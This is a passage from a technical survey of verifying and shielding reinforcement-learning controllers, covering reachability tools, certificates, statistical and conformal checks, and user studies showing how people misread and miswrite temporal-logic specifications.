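| fixed controller for the repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |

Safety learned through a constraint may not hold when the environment changes. The controller in the second row met the requirements in every training run but in almost none after such a change. In the test, the repairing shield replaced the DQN's action on 19% of steps, so the network was far from safe by itself.

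In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must not run out of oxygen, oxygen ran down faster in the test environment than assumed in the specification. The repairing shield kept the oxygen rule and dropped some of the requirements to reach divers at particular depths. The fixed shield, built for the original model, failed. Two methods that learned the constraint stayed safe here, but only with very cautious policies that collected much less reward.

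The proof of correctness shows that the repaired specification fits what has happened, that some controller can satisfy it, and that its requirements are no stronger than before, but not that the mine's engineers would have given up the same requirement. The new rule leaves the water high while methane is present, and the specification needed an added assumption that methane-free periods keep coming. The repair also starts only after an assumption has failed. A pump controller can pause during the repair, but a car moving at 20 m/s can't, because it travels 2 m every tenth of a second.

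### Tools and the effect on performance

Even with a model, building a shield used to take considerable expertise. The main synthesis tool for probabilistic environments, Tempest, ran from the command line, and users had to parse its output and write their own code to connect it to a learning algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy lets users build and connect a shield in a few lines of Python, and works with the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. They also provide a set of grid worlds from which the program generates the shield's model automatically. For any other environment, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps observations to the model's states.

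The tool makes shields easier to use but doesn't strengthen their guarantee. Its threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk can accumulate as it did on the slope. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones. The tool also stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small environments.

On the lava grid, where the agent slipped with a fixed probability of 0.1, Pranger and Könighofer used shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Both shields allowed only a few falls, and the agents earned high reward early in training. In a second grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. It quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught when it had an absolute shield, but without a shield it never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

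A shield doesn't always reduce task performance. When accidents end runs early, blocking them gives the learner more useful experience and lets it focus on learning the task. A shield does reduce performance when safe actions are slow, as with the drone that keeps leaving its post to recharge, or when a conservative model makes it block harmless actions. More data can reduce the second kind of loss but not the first.

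## Checking the trained controller against its specification

Engineers have to check the trained network if they want to know whether a shielded delivery robot will ever bring the parcel to room B, or if they want to run a controller safely without a shield.

Training a network on a formal specification does not prove that the network satisfies it. The theorems about reward apply to the optimal policy, which training may not have found. Training also covers only the states that a robot happened to visit, so the reward can level off near its maximum even though the network would drive the robot into a stairwell from a corner of the floor that no training run crossed.

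Checking the network by itself isn't enough either. Suppose a program proves that a car's network always brakes at 5 m/s² or more when an obstacle is within 40 m. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so it stops in time. At 25 m/s it needs 62.5 m and crashes, even though the proof still holds. For this reason, Mitsch insists in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (2024) on checking the closed loop, in which the network picks an action, the machine moves, and the network receives the new state.

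Tool developers hold separate competitions for verifying isolated networks (VNN-COMP) and closed loops (a category of ARCH-COMP). Even verifying an isolated network is NP-complete (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), so no known method is fast in every case.

### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis takes the network, equations for the machine's motion, a set of starting states and a time limit. For each step, it computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe for that period from every starting state in the given set, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated. If one of the computed sets lies entirely inside the goal, the machine is certain to reach the goal.

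Computing the exact sets is generally intractable for a neural network and a nonlinear machine. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, describes the usual alternative, which is to compute a larger set guaranteed to contain the exact one and then repeat the calculation from it. Any extra states in the larger set are therefore treated as reachable in the next step.

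Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, and x is its signed distance from the centre line. At each step the network steers it halfway back, so its correction is u = −0.5x and its next position is x + u. The robot starts within 1 m of the line and must stay within 2 m. A crude tool first bounds the network's output, which gives u between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds this range to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it no longer accounts for the fact that a robot on the right always steers left.

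| Step | Where the robot can be | Range the tool computes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | within 1 m | within 1 m |
| 1 | within 0.5 m | within 1.5 m |
| 2 | within 0.25 m | within 2.25 m |
| 10 | within 0.001 m | within 57.7 m |

At step 2 the computed range crosses the 2 m limit, though the robot is almost back on the line. The tool can only report that the check was inconclusive, because the overlap might be real or come from the surplus.

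The shape of the sets adds a second error. If the true set is an upright square that rotates by 45 degrees at each step without growing, the smallest upright box around it after one step is 1.41 times as wide as the square. A tool that rotates the previous box and encloses it in a new one at each step compounds this error, and after ten steps its box is 32 times too wide.

Better tools track how the correction depends on the position. They might prove that u always lies within 0.05 of −0.5x, so the next position lies within 0.05 of 0.5x. The computed range then shrinks along with the true one, and the surplus never exceeds 0.1 m. The surplus stays small because the robot's steering reduces errors. In a system that amplifies small deviations, it still grows with the horizon.

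A tool can also split the set into pieces and analyse each one, because straight-line bounds fit a curve more closely over a short stretch. But halving the range of each of 12 state variables already gives 4,096 pieces.

### What current tools can prove

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine linear bounds and splitting in an algorithm called CLIPPER. It represents the network and the machine's equations over the whole period as one graph, and splits where it estimates that doing so will tighten the result most. They compared it with five other tools on the 12 test cases from ARCH-COMP 2025. In four cases, simulations indicated that the specification was false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, and no other tool proved a case that CLIPPER missed.

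These are five of its proofs and its two failures.

| Machine | State variables | Hidden layers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car with adaptive cruise control | 6 | five of 20 units | 5 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| rotating rigid body | 6 | three of 64 | 3 s | proved in 3.5 s |
| unicycle model of a car | 4 | one of 500 | 10 s | proved in 79 s |
| robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | two of 64 | 6 s | proved in 865 s |
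| the same robot, adversarial training | 4 | two of 64 | 6 s | proved in 106 s |
| quadrotor | 12 | three of 64 | 5 s | inconclusive |
| docking spacecraft | 4 | two of 256 | 40 s | inconclusive |

None of the six tools settled the last two. The spacecraft has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but its starting positions cover a square 36 m wide and the period to be checked is long. Mitsch remarked in 2024 that over-approximation in practice limits guarantees to seconds, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. The new results have not changed that limit much.

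The way a controller is trained affects how long the check takes. The two obstacle-avoiding robots have networks of the same size, but CLIPPER checked the one trained to withstand disturbed inputs in an eighth of the time. CORA, an older tool that describes sets with more flexible shapes than boxes, took 7 seconds on that robot and 265 on the other. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle, probably because the set of states rotates as the unicycle turns.

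Most of the surplus in these tests came from the equations of motion, so CLIPPER never split on individual neurons, although it can. The size of the network wasn't the main obstacle. In the unicycle's network, only 7 of the 500 neurons were ever uncertain during the first pass.

CLIPPER checks the machine only at separate time steps, so it could miss a narrow obstacle between two positions. The step length can also change the machine's behaviour. One of the six proved cases, left out of the table, is a cart on a spring that must stay inside a box. With the one-second step printed in the paper, the cart leaves the box at the third step whatever the controller does. Five tools still certified it, so the tests presumably used a shorter step.

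Checking a controller is much harder when its input comes from a camera. In a second test, a car had to brake for a stopped obstacle using a convolutional network. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could neither prove safety nor find a crash in 3,868 of them. With another 120 hours of computation on a graphics processor, CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, some by showing that drag alone would slow the car enough. The other 2,752, more than a quarter of all the cells, remained unsettled. The images came from a generator network with four small random inputs, so the safety results hold only for images of that kind.

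An analysis can also run backwards, starting from the obstacle and computing every state from which the machine might hit it. If no starting state is among them, the controller is safe. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis and reports better performance than with forward analysis alone. Disturbances make the outcome uncertain, so a backward analysis from the obstacle must include every state that might lead to it, while one from the goal can include only states that are certain to reach it.

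In all these benchmarks, the machine only has to reach a goal or avoid a region. To check the delivery formula, a tool would also have to follow the task automaton. At some step, part of the computed set may lie inside room A and the rest outside, so the tool has to track both "A still to visit" and "B still to visit" from then on. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 overview, lists the limited range of properties that tools can check as an open challenge, along with scalability.

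### Certificates that cover an endless run

A certificate is a function that proves safety for all time using a condition on a single step instead of a long chain of sets. Finding one requires the policy, a model of the machine, and the safe and unsafe regions. For the corridor robot, the function could be h(x) = 1.5 − |x|, which is positive at every starting position and negative beyond 2 m. If the network also takes every state with h ≥ 0 to a state with h ≥ 0, the robot can never get more than 1.5 m from the line.

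This is also a barrier function, but no filter corrects the policy, so the policy's own action must meet the condition in every state.

Engineers can train the policy together with a second network that serves as h. Training checks the condition at sampled states, and a verifier then searches for any state where it fails. Suppose the verifier finds that at x = 1.4 the policy steers the wrong way and ends at 1.6. The training program adds this counterexample to its data, adjusts both networks, and runs the verifier again. When the verifier proves that no counterexample is left, both the policy and its certificate are finished.

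The verifier checks only one step ahead, so errors don't build up as they do in reachability analysis, but it has to cover the whole region where h ≥ 0, including states that the robot would never enter. The loop may also never end, and a failed search doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues say that certificates are often challenging to compute in practice, and Sanano and colleagues report that these methods scale only to small and medium-sized networks.

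If outcomes are random, the certificate can bound a probability instead. Suppose the delivery robot is k cells from the stairwell. Each step takes it one cell further away with probability 0.9 and one cell closer with probability 0.1, and the run ends at the goal, 10 cells from the stairwell. Let V = (1/9)ᵏ, which equals 1 in the stairwell. The average value of V after one step is

0.1 · (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.9 · (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ = (1/9)ᵏ,

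the same as before the step. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. By a standard theorem, Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever climbs to 1 is at most its starting value. From three cells away, the robot therefore falls with probability at most 1/729, or about 0.14%.

A second function, the distance to the goal, can prove liveness. It falls by 0.8 cells per step on average, so a run that starts seven cells from the goal lasts at most 8.75 steps on average. Every run therefore ends with probability 1, and since at most 0.14% of runs end in the stairwell, the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 99.86%. Both results depend on the assumed slip rate. If the robot slips on 20% of its steps, its true risk of falling is about 1.6%, more than 11 times the certified limit.

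### Proving the rules and checking the network separately

Mitsch proposes a two-step method that would also give guarantees without a time limit. As with the proof-based filters described earlier, an engineer lists the actions allowed in each situation, here called a control envelope, and uses a theorem prover to show that every controller within it is safe. A neural-network verifier then shows in advance that the network stays within the envelope for every input, so no filter has to correct the network while it runs. The verifier does not need the equations of motion, because the first step already accounts for them.

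The proofs use differential game logic, which adds an adversary's choices to the model, so the car in front can brake at the worst possible moment. The engineer writes only the basic requirement, such as "never collide", and the proof determines how early the car must brake. In STL, the engineer would have to write that braking condition by hand. Mitsch also prefers theorem provers because a bug in the large programs behind reachability analysis could produce a false guarantee.

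If the network leaves the envelope, the verifier returns the region where this happens. Engineers can retrain the network there, split the region to certify part of it, or guard it with a shield. The envelope can also supply a reward during training by giving each action a safety margin. A negative margin means that an accident will follow unless a fallback controller takes over, so the learner gets a warning before the car crashes.

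Mitsch's paper sketches this framework but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often retraining succeeds or how large a network the method can handle. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) is one later application, and it uses the theorem prover that Mitsch proposes.

### Replacing the network with something readable

Another approach is to use the network and a supply of states to extract a simpler controller, which can be a decision tree, a short program or an automaton, and check that instead. To extract a tree, an engineer runs the network, records its action in each state, and fits a tree to these state-action pairs. The tree will make small mistakes that lead it to unfamiliar states, so the engineer also runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in those states, and fits the tree again.

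A tree is easier to verify because it divides the states into boxes and takes a fixed action in each. A reachability tool then has to approximate only the machine, not the controller. But boxes can fit a smooth rule badly. The braking car of the previous section needs v²/16 metres to stop, and a tree that compares one variable at a time can only approximate this curve with steps. If one branch covers all speeds from 20 to 25 m/s, the car has to brake 39 m from the obstacle even at 20 m/s, when 25 m would be enough. Adding branches reduces this extra distance but makes the tree harder to read.

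Deshmukh's project aimed to distil the network and machine, as one system, into symbolic automata, whose transitions carry conditions on real-valued quantities, such as "distance to A is below 0.5 m". For a patrol robot, the result might have two states, "heading for A" and "heading for B", which a person could compare directly with the task automaton.

Little public evidence shows how far the project got with this. The articles the National Science Foundation lists under the award deal with training from STL and with statistical verification. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, a paper from the same group by Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, instead uses such automata to state the task before training. *Automaton Distillation* (2023) has a similar name but aims to transfer what one network has learned to a new task.

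The main weakness of extraction is that a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network. If the two agree on 99% of states, and disagreements are independent, a run of 200 steps contains at least one disagreement with probability 87%. Engineers can avoid this problem by installing the tree in the robot, though it may perform worse than the network. They can also extract a description that is guaranteed to include everything the network does, and possibly more, so that a safety proof for the description also covers the network. Mitsch suggests this for control envelopes, using a tool called Fanoos that answers questions such as "what does the network do when the lead car is far away?"

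### Running the controller many times

Statistical checks bound how often the controller violates a formula. They require a simulator or a real machine, the formula and a probability distribution over test conditions, but no equations for the system and no access to the network. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, so 3,000 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the violation rate. With one violation in 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.16%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean runs.

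The size of the network doesn't affect these numbers, but the bound holds only for the conditions the tests sampled. If every test used a dry floor, the bound doesn't apply to a wet one.

Repeated retraining and retesting can also undermine the 3,000-run test. A controller with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers test 20 successive controllers that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

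Falsification searches for a violation instead of estimating how often violations occur. An optimizer varies the starting state and the disturbances to make the robustness as low as possible. If the robustness becomes negative, the optimizer stops and returns the run, which engineers can replay and add to the training data. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. Violations found this way also can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because the optimizer selects unusual conditions. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note that industry widely uses this kind of testing because it scales well. Reachability tools use it too. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe how CORA usually simulates random runs before it attempts a proof.

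Conformal prediction bounds the robustness of the next run by ranking earlier runs. Suppose engineers compute the robustness of 99 independent runs. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it scores below the fifth-lowest of the 99 with probability 5%. If that fifth-lowest score is positive, the next run satisfies the formula with probability at least 95%. The bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the new run comes from the same one.

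One article under Deshmukh's award applies the idea to a model with uncertain parameters. The user supplies a distribution for the parameters, and the program uses simulations to train a fast substitute model that predicts the robustness. Conformal prediction then puts an interval around the prediction. The program can also refine the result for parts of the parameter range, so an engineer can restrict the machine to conditions where it is reliable.

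### A conformal monitor for an aircraft engine

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) use conformal prediction while the controller is running. They trained PPO to set the throttle of a simulated F-16. The simulator held the aircraft's state fixed except for airspeed and engine power. The basic formula requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

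A simple linear model predicts the next airspeed for each possible throttle setting. The program adds a margin on both sides of each prediction, large enough to contain 70% of the model's errors in earlier runs. It checks six steps ahead and picks a throttle setting for which even the worst airspeed in the resulting interval satisfies the formula. If no setting qualifies, it picks the one with the highest robustness.

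The comparison included PPO alone and PPO with a plain limit on how fast the throttle can change. Each figure is the share of 20 runs that satisfied the formula.

| Conditions | Required accuracy | PPO alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undisturbed | 5% for 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| moderate disturbance | 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| strong disturbance | 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

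The disturbances and the required accuracy changed together, so the fall to 60% doesn't show the effect of the disturbances alone. With 20 runs, the gain over PPO alone in the last row is probably real, but the gap between 15 and 19 successes could easily be due to chance. For 19 successes in 20 runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is 78%.

Beirami and Islam's settings don't support their description of the guarantee as strong. Each interval contains 70% of errors, so if the errors at successive steps are independent, all six predictions stay inside their intervals only 12% of the time. They also measured the errors in undisturbed flight, and the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change unless the margin is widened to match. With the filter, settling after a change of target speed took 6.3 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for PPO alone.

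### Regulators, designers and retraining

Sanano and colleagues also tested whether SAFE-SMART, their method for checking black-box robots against regulators' STL rules, can guide retraining. Regulators collect 100 recorded runs and report three figures for each rule: the share of runs that satisfy it, the total robustness and the worst robustness. Designers use the report to change the reward and retrain, and the regulators test again.

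They tried one round of this on a car in the video game *Mario Kart* and on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. After the first report, the car's designers raised the penalty for leaving the track, added one for speeding, and relaxed the penalty for slow laps, which had encouraged speeding. The TurtleBot's designers penalized jerky turns and increased the penalty for being close to obstacles.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it, before | After | Worst robustness, before | After |
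|---|---|---|---|---|
| car: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| car: finish a lap in 1,100 steps | 86% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| robot: reach the goal in 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.23 |

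Average compliance improved for all six rules, but for three of them the worst violation was as bad as before. For a safety rule, the worst violation may matter more than the average. Even if 100 out of 100 runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still about 3%.

The robot's results also don't separate the effect of the new reward from that of longer training. Its first version trained for only 500 episodes, and Sanano and colleagues describe it as not well trained. The second had both the new reward and a few hundred more episodes. A third version with the extra episodes but the old reward would have shown how much the regulators' report contributed.

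They also ran both versions on a real TurtleBot3, in an enclosure a quarter the area of the simulated one and at half the speed. The first often failed to reach its goal. The second reached it but turned more often than in simulation.

Sanano and colleagues warn that the method works poorly for rules about rare events. The track rule applies only after the car has left the track, so a run in which the car never leaves counts as a success. A controller could therefore pass all 100 runs without ever having to return to the track.

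## From what people want to a formula

Every check in the previous section compares a controller with a formula, so none of them can detect that the formula is wrong. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them.

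A formula has advantages over a person who corrects a machine while it learns. It has one exact meaning, engineers can reuse it on any machine with the same propositions, and a verifier can test a controller against it. But a person can object to something nobody anticipated.

### What a human driver adds

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) let people steer a simulated car while deep reinforcement learning trained its controller. The car had to change lanes and overtake on a two-lane road without hitting the road edge or anyone on the road. The network received a 45 × 80 image showing what type of object each pixel belonged to, and it controlled only the steering. A participant took control by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the network took over again once the wheel had stayed still for 0.2 seconds.

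The program stored the participant's steering in the replay buffer and trained the network partly to imitate it. It gave imitation more weight when its value estimate for the participant's action was well above its estimate for the network's own action, and less weight as training went on.

Forty people took part in six experiments. In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers could intervene in 30 of every 100 training runs, with 500 runs in total. Reward during training averaged −0.65, compared with −1.14 for the same algorithm without guidance, and runs averaged 93 steps instead of 44. These averages include the steps on which a person was steering, so they partly reflect the person's driving.

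The tests after training do not have this problem. In five road scenarios not used in training, the guided controller completed every run, while the unguided one completed 84.6%. Four other methods that used human driving completed between 65% and 85%. All these percentages are consistent with 26 test runs per method. If there were 26, the unguided controller failed four times, and the gap between it and the guided controller could be due to chance.

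The study's ten drivers could correct the controller by turning the wheel, without explaining what was wrong. A formula has to replace this kind of guidance. But nobody can verify a controller against what those drivers would have corrected, and they could only correct mistakes that happened in front of them. The study doesn't compare human guidance with a formula, and its controllers also learned from a handwritten reward for keeping clear of obstacles and steering smoothly.

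### A formula that permits the collision

Suppose a designer wants a car to stop for pedestrians and writes "whenever a pedestrian is seen, eventually stop", or

G (p ⇒ F s).

| Run | Satisfies the formula? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| the car sees a pedestrian and stops in time | yes | yes |
| the car sees a pedestrian, hits them and stops later | yes | no |
| the camera misses the pedestrian and the car hits them | yes | no |
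| the car slows down, the pedestrian crosses, and the car never stops | no | yes |

Training will find the behaviour in the second row if it earns more reward. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead for the whole ten-second run. The program gives a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and, to discourage slow driving, 0.01 for every metre travelled. A car that stays short of the pedestrian can earn at most 1.40. A car that drives through the pedestrian and brakes in the last 2.5 seconds covers 175 m and earns 2.75. The learning algorithm is working correctly when it produces the second policy, because that policy satisfies the formula and has the higher reward.

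This mistake can stay hidden if the simulator ends the run at every collision, as the one used by Wu and colleagues did. On a finite trace, "eventually" means before the end, so a run that ends in a collision before the car has stopped violates the formula, and the car learns to brake in time. But if engineers later apply the same formula to a recorded drive that continues after the impact, the drive satisfies the formula despite the collision.

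Greenman, Prasad and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) with a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually eats" is enough. On an endless trace, the formula also needs the proposition "the ice cream has melted" and must require that it eventually becomes true and stays true. The car's formula is missing a proposition for the collision.

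Adding a time bound rules out the policy that brakes at the end of the run, but a bound that works at one speed can fail at another. G (p ⇒ F[0,3] s) requires the car to stop within three seconds. From 20 m/s the car needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so it can wait half a second before braking and come to rest after 35 m. It would stop in time for a pedestrian 40 m away but hit one who steps out 30 m away, even though braking at once would have avoided the collision. Shortening the bound to 2.5 seconds removes the delay at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the car needs 3.75 seconds to stop, so no controller could satisfy the formula.

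The designer can instead let c stand for a collision and write G (p ⇒ (¬c U s)). Whenever the car sees a pedestrian, it must then stop, and must not hit anyone before it does. The formula still holds if the car stops in the same time step in which it hits the pedestrian, because "until" requires ¬c only at earlier steps. Adding the separate rule G ¬c excludes this case and also covers pedestrians the camera misses.

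The run with the missed pedestrian satisfies the original formula vacuously, because the condition "a pedestrian is seen" was never true. The previous section's rule about returning to the track had the same weakness. If the policy can affect what the camera captures, it may even learn to keep pedestrians out of view. Engineers can detect vacuous satisfaction by counting the runs in which the condition was true, and by checking that the formula rejects a few runs they already know are bad.

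One defence of formulas is that people can inspect them. The faulty formula has only two propositions, and a careful reader could notice in a minute that neither represents a collision. The same mistake would be much harder to find in the weights of a network. The strength of this defence depends on whether people notice such mistakes.

### Whether people notice

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 positions from a grid version of capture the flag, together with an STL specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some satisfying plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. The opposing players never moved.

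The specifications came as raw formulas, indented English translations or decision trees. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned more money for correct answers.

On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards that answer. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan, instead of considering every plan. An inspector who did this with the pedestrian formula would picture the car stopping in time and approve the formula.

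People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Most participants preferred the English text, but no format led to significantly better answers, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only source of difficulty.

Siu and colleagues also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

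The experiment was demanding because participants had to think about every possible plan in a game they had just learned. Professional engineers would have more practice, more time and more to lose from a mistake, but they would also face longer formulas than those in the study, which had at most 49 symbols.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". A control group only had to answer. The others had to draw three winning trajectories before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that satisfied the specification before answering "invalid". For some of them, a program checked whether each drawing satisfied the specification.

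Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The rise from 45% doesn't show progress, because guessing is right more often with two possible answers than with three. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 18 people, and the study would often have missed an improvement of less than about 14 points. Participants who got automatic feedback could also give up after three failed drawings, and their guesses then counted as wrong.

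Three winning trajectories also can't prove that a specification is valid, since a single losing trajectory would prove it invalid. A program can search for that losing trajectory much more thoroughly than a person with a mouse, provided someone has defined losing. The game's rules supply that definition, but for a car, it is what designers are trying to write down.

### Typical mistakes in reading and writing

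Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist introduced LTL incorrectly in a talk and nobody in the audience spotted the error at the time, though some of them knew the logic. Over two years, they surveyed 29 researchers who had used LTL before and three groups of students. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether traces satisfied formulas. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped to separate misunderstandings from slips.

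These are some of the common mistakes, with examples for a robot.

| Formula | Common mistake | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| motor on U at destination | the robot may never arrive | the robot must arrive |
| motor on U at destination | the motor must be off on arrival | the motor may stay on |
| p ⇒ s, for "whenever p, then s" | it applies at every step | it applies only at the first step, because G is missing |
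| b, for "reach B at some point" | it allows B to come later | the robot must start in B, because F is missing |
| G (p ⇒ s) | s must hold one step after p | s must hold at the same step as p |

The misprinted office-robot rule in the first section, which lacked a pair of brackets, also belongs to a type in their catalogue.

The 2024 study added questions about finite traces and tested new groups, including attendees of a symposium on temporal logic and artificial intelligence. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The questions differed between groups, so only the two figures within a row are roughly comparable.

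| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students (2022) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2022) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students thinking aloud (2022) | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium respondents (2024) | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL (2024) | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course after it (2024) | 39% | 63% |

Every group found formulas harder to write than to read, and the written formula determines what the controller learns. The most common writing error in 2022 was leaving out "always" (G), which can remove nearly all of the protection from a safety rule. For example, if someone writes "¬o" instead of "G ¬o", the formula only requires the robot to start outside the stairwell.

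Reading may also be harder than the middle column suggests. A person can turn "red U green" into "red is on until green is on" without knowing whether green must ever come on, so the researchers added questions about specific traces.

Both studies used short formulas about panels of lights or a toy locomotive. Participants could not run a tool to check what their formulas meant, although working engineers usually can.

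### Letting a language model write it

Large language models can write the formulas. Lang2LTL (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) finds the places mentioned in an instruction, replaces them with placeholders, translates the sentence into LTL, and puts the places back. It can therefore handle a new city's map without new training sentences. NL2TL (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea with a training set of 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, and reported over 95% accuracy after some extra training on each new subject.

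If each rule is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten rules in a specification will be right only 60% of the time. These figures also measure only agreement with a reference formula. A perfect translator would still turn "whenever a pedestrian is seen, eventually stop" into the faulty formula above, because the mistake is in the English.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plausible but incorrect translation. One candidate for the sentence "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first" is r ∧ F G ¬r. This formula wrongly requires the light to be on in the first state, and it then allows the light to flash any number of times before going off for good. The correct formula is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), which requires the light to stay off until some state where it is on, and to stay off in every state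 after that.

Even a correct formula needs a labelling function. Li and colleagues compare a formula without one to a boss's order to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*".

### Choosing between formulas by judging examples

The people in these studies made fewer mistakes judging a specific trace than writing a formula. The symposium respondents, for example, got 8% of the trace questions and 34% of the writing questions wrong. Prasad and colleagues use this difference in PICK, a method that never requires the user to write or read a formula.

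A language model proposes several candidate formulas for the user's sentence, and a program adds variants that contain typical misunderstandings. The program takes two candidates and looks for a trace that satisfies one but not the other. The user says whether that trace is acceptable, and the program discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer. If one candidate remains, the program returns it, and if none does, it reports a problem.

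Suppose the two candidates are G (p ⇒ F s) and G (p ⇒ (¬c U s)). The trace {p}, {c}, {s}, in which the car sees a pedestrian, hits someone and then stops, satisfies only the first. Anyone can reject that behavior, so one question rules out the faulty formula.

In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL used the method by classifying traces. They made a median of 13 classifications for a problem with nine candidates, 10 for one with seven and 8 for one with three. These numbers measure effort, not how often people ended up with the formula they wanted.

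*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale. The user labels traces and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the search can start from millions. If every question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 answers would narrow a million candidates to one. But one mistaken answer would eliminate the intended formula.

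These methods also can't test anything that the candidates leave out. If every candidate uses only p and s, the trace for the fatal run is {p}, {}, {s}, meaning "pedestrian seen, nothing, stopped", and the user has no reason to reject it. Showing a video of the simulated run would help, because the collision would be visible even though no proposition describes it. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example runs next to a specification, and asking them which of several specifications is valid rather than whether a single one is.

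It also helps to compute why a trace satisfies a formula. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation: a set of events that is enough to guarantee the result, and a set of events that would have to change to reverse it. For G (p ⇒ F s) on the fatal run, a sufficient explanation is that the car is stationary at the last step. An engineer who sees that the collision made no difference to the result would know that the formula is missing something. Tests on real event logs show that Fionda and colleagues' program can compute such explanations, but not how well the explanations help people.

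Another option is to teach people temporal logic. Prasad and colleagues also built LTL Tutor, a website where each wrong answer corresponds to one misunderstanding. This lets the site give feedback on that misunderstanding and choose the next questions to suit the learner. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches the basics of reading temporal logic, though its designers say it can't replace a course.

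### Learning the formula from demonstrations

If people can do a task but can't describe it, a program can try to infer the formula from their demonstrations. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2018) presents a method for finding a formula that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour would. If random behaviour satisfies a formula with probability q and all n demonstrations satisfy it, the formula's score is (1/q)ⁿ.

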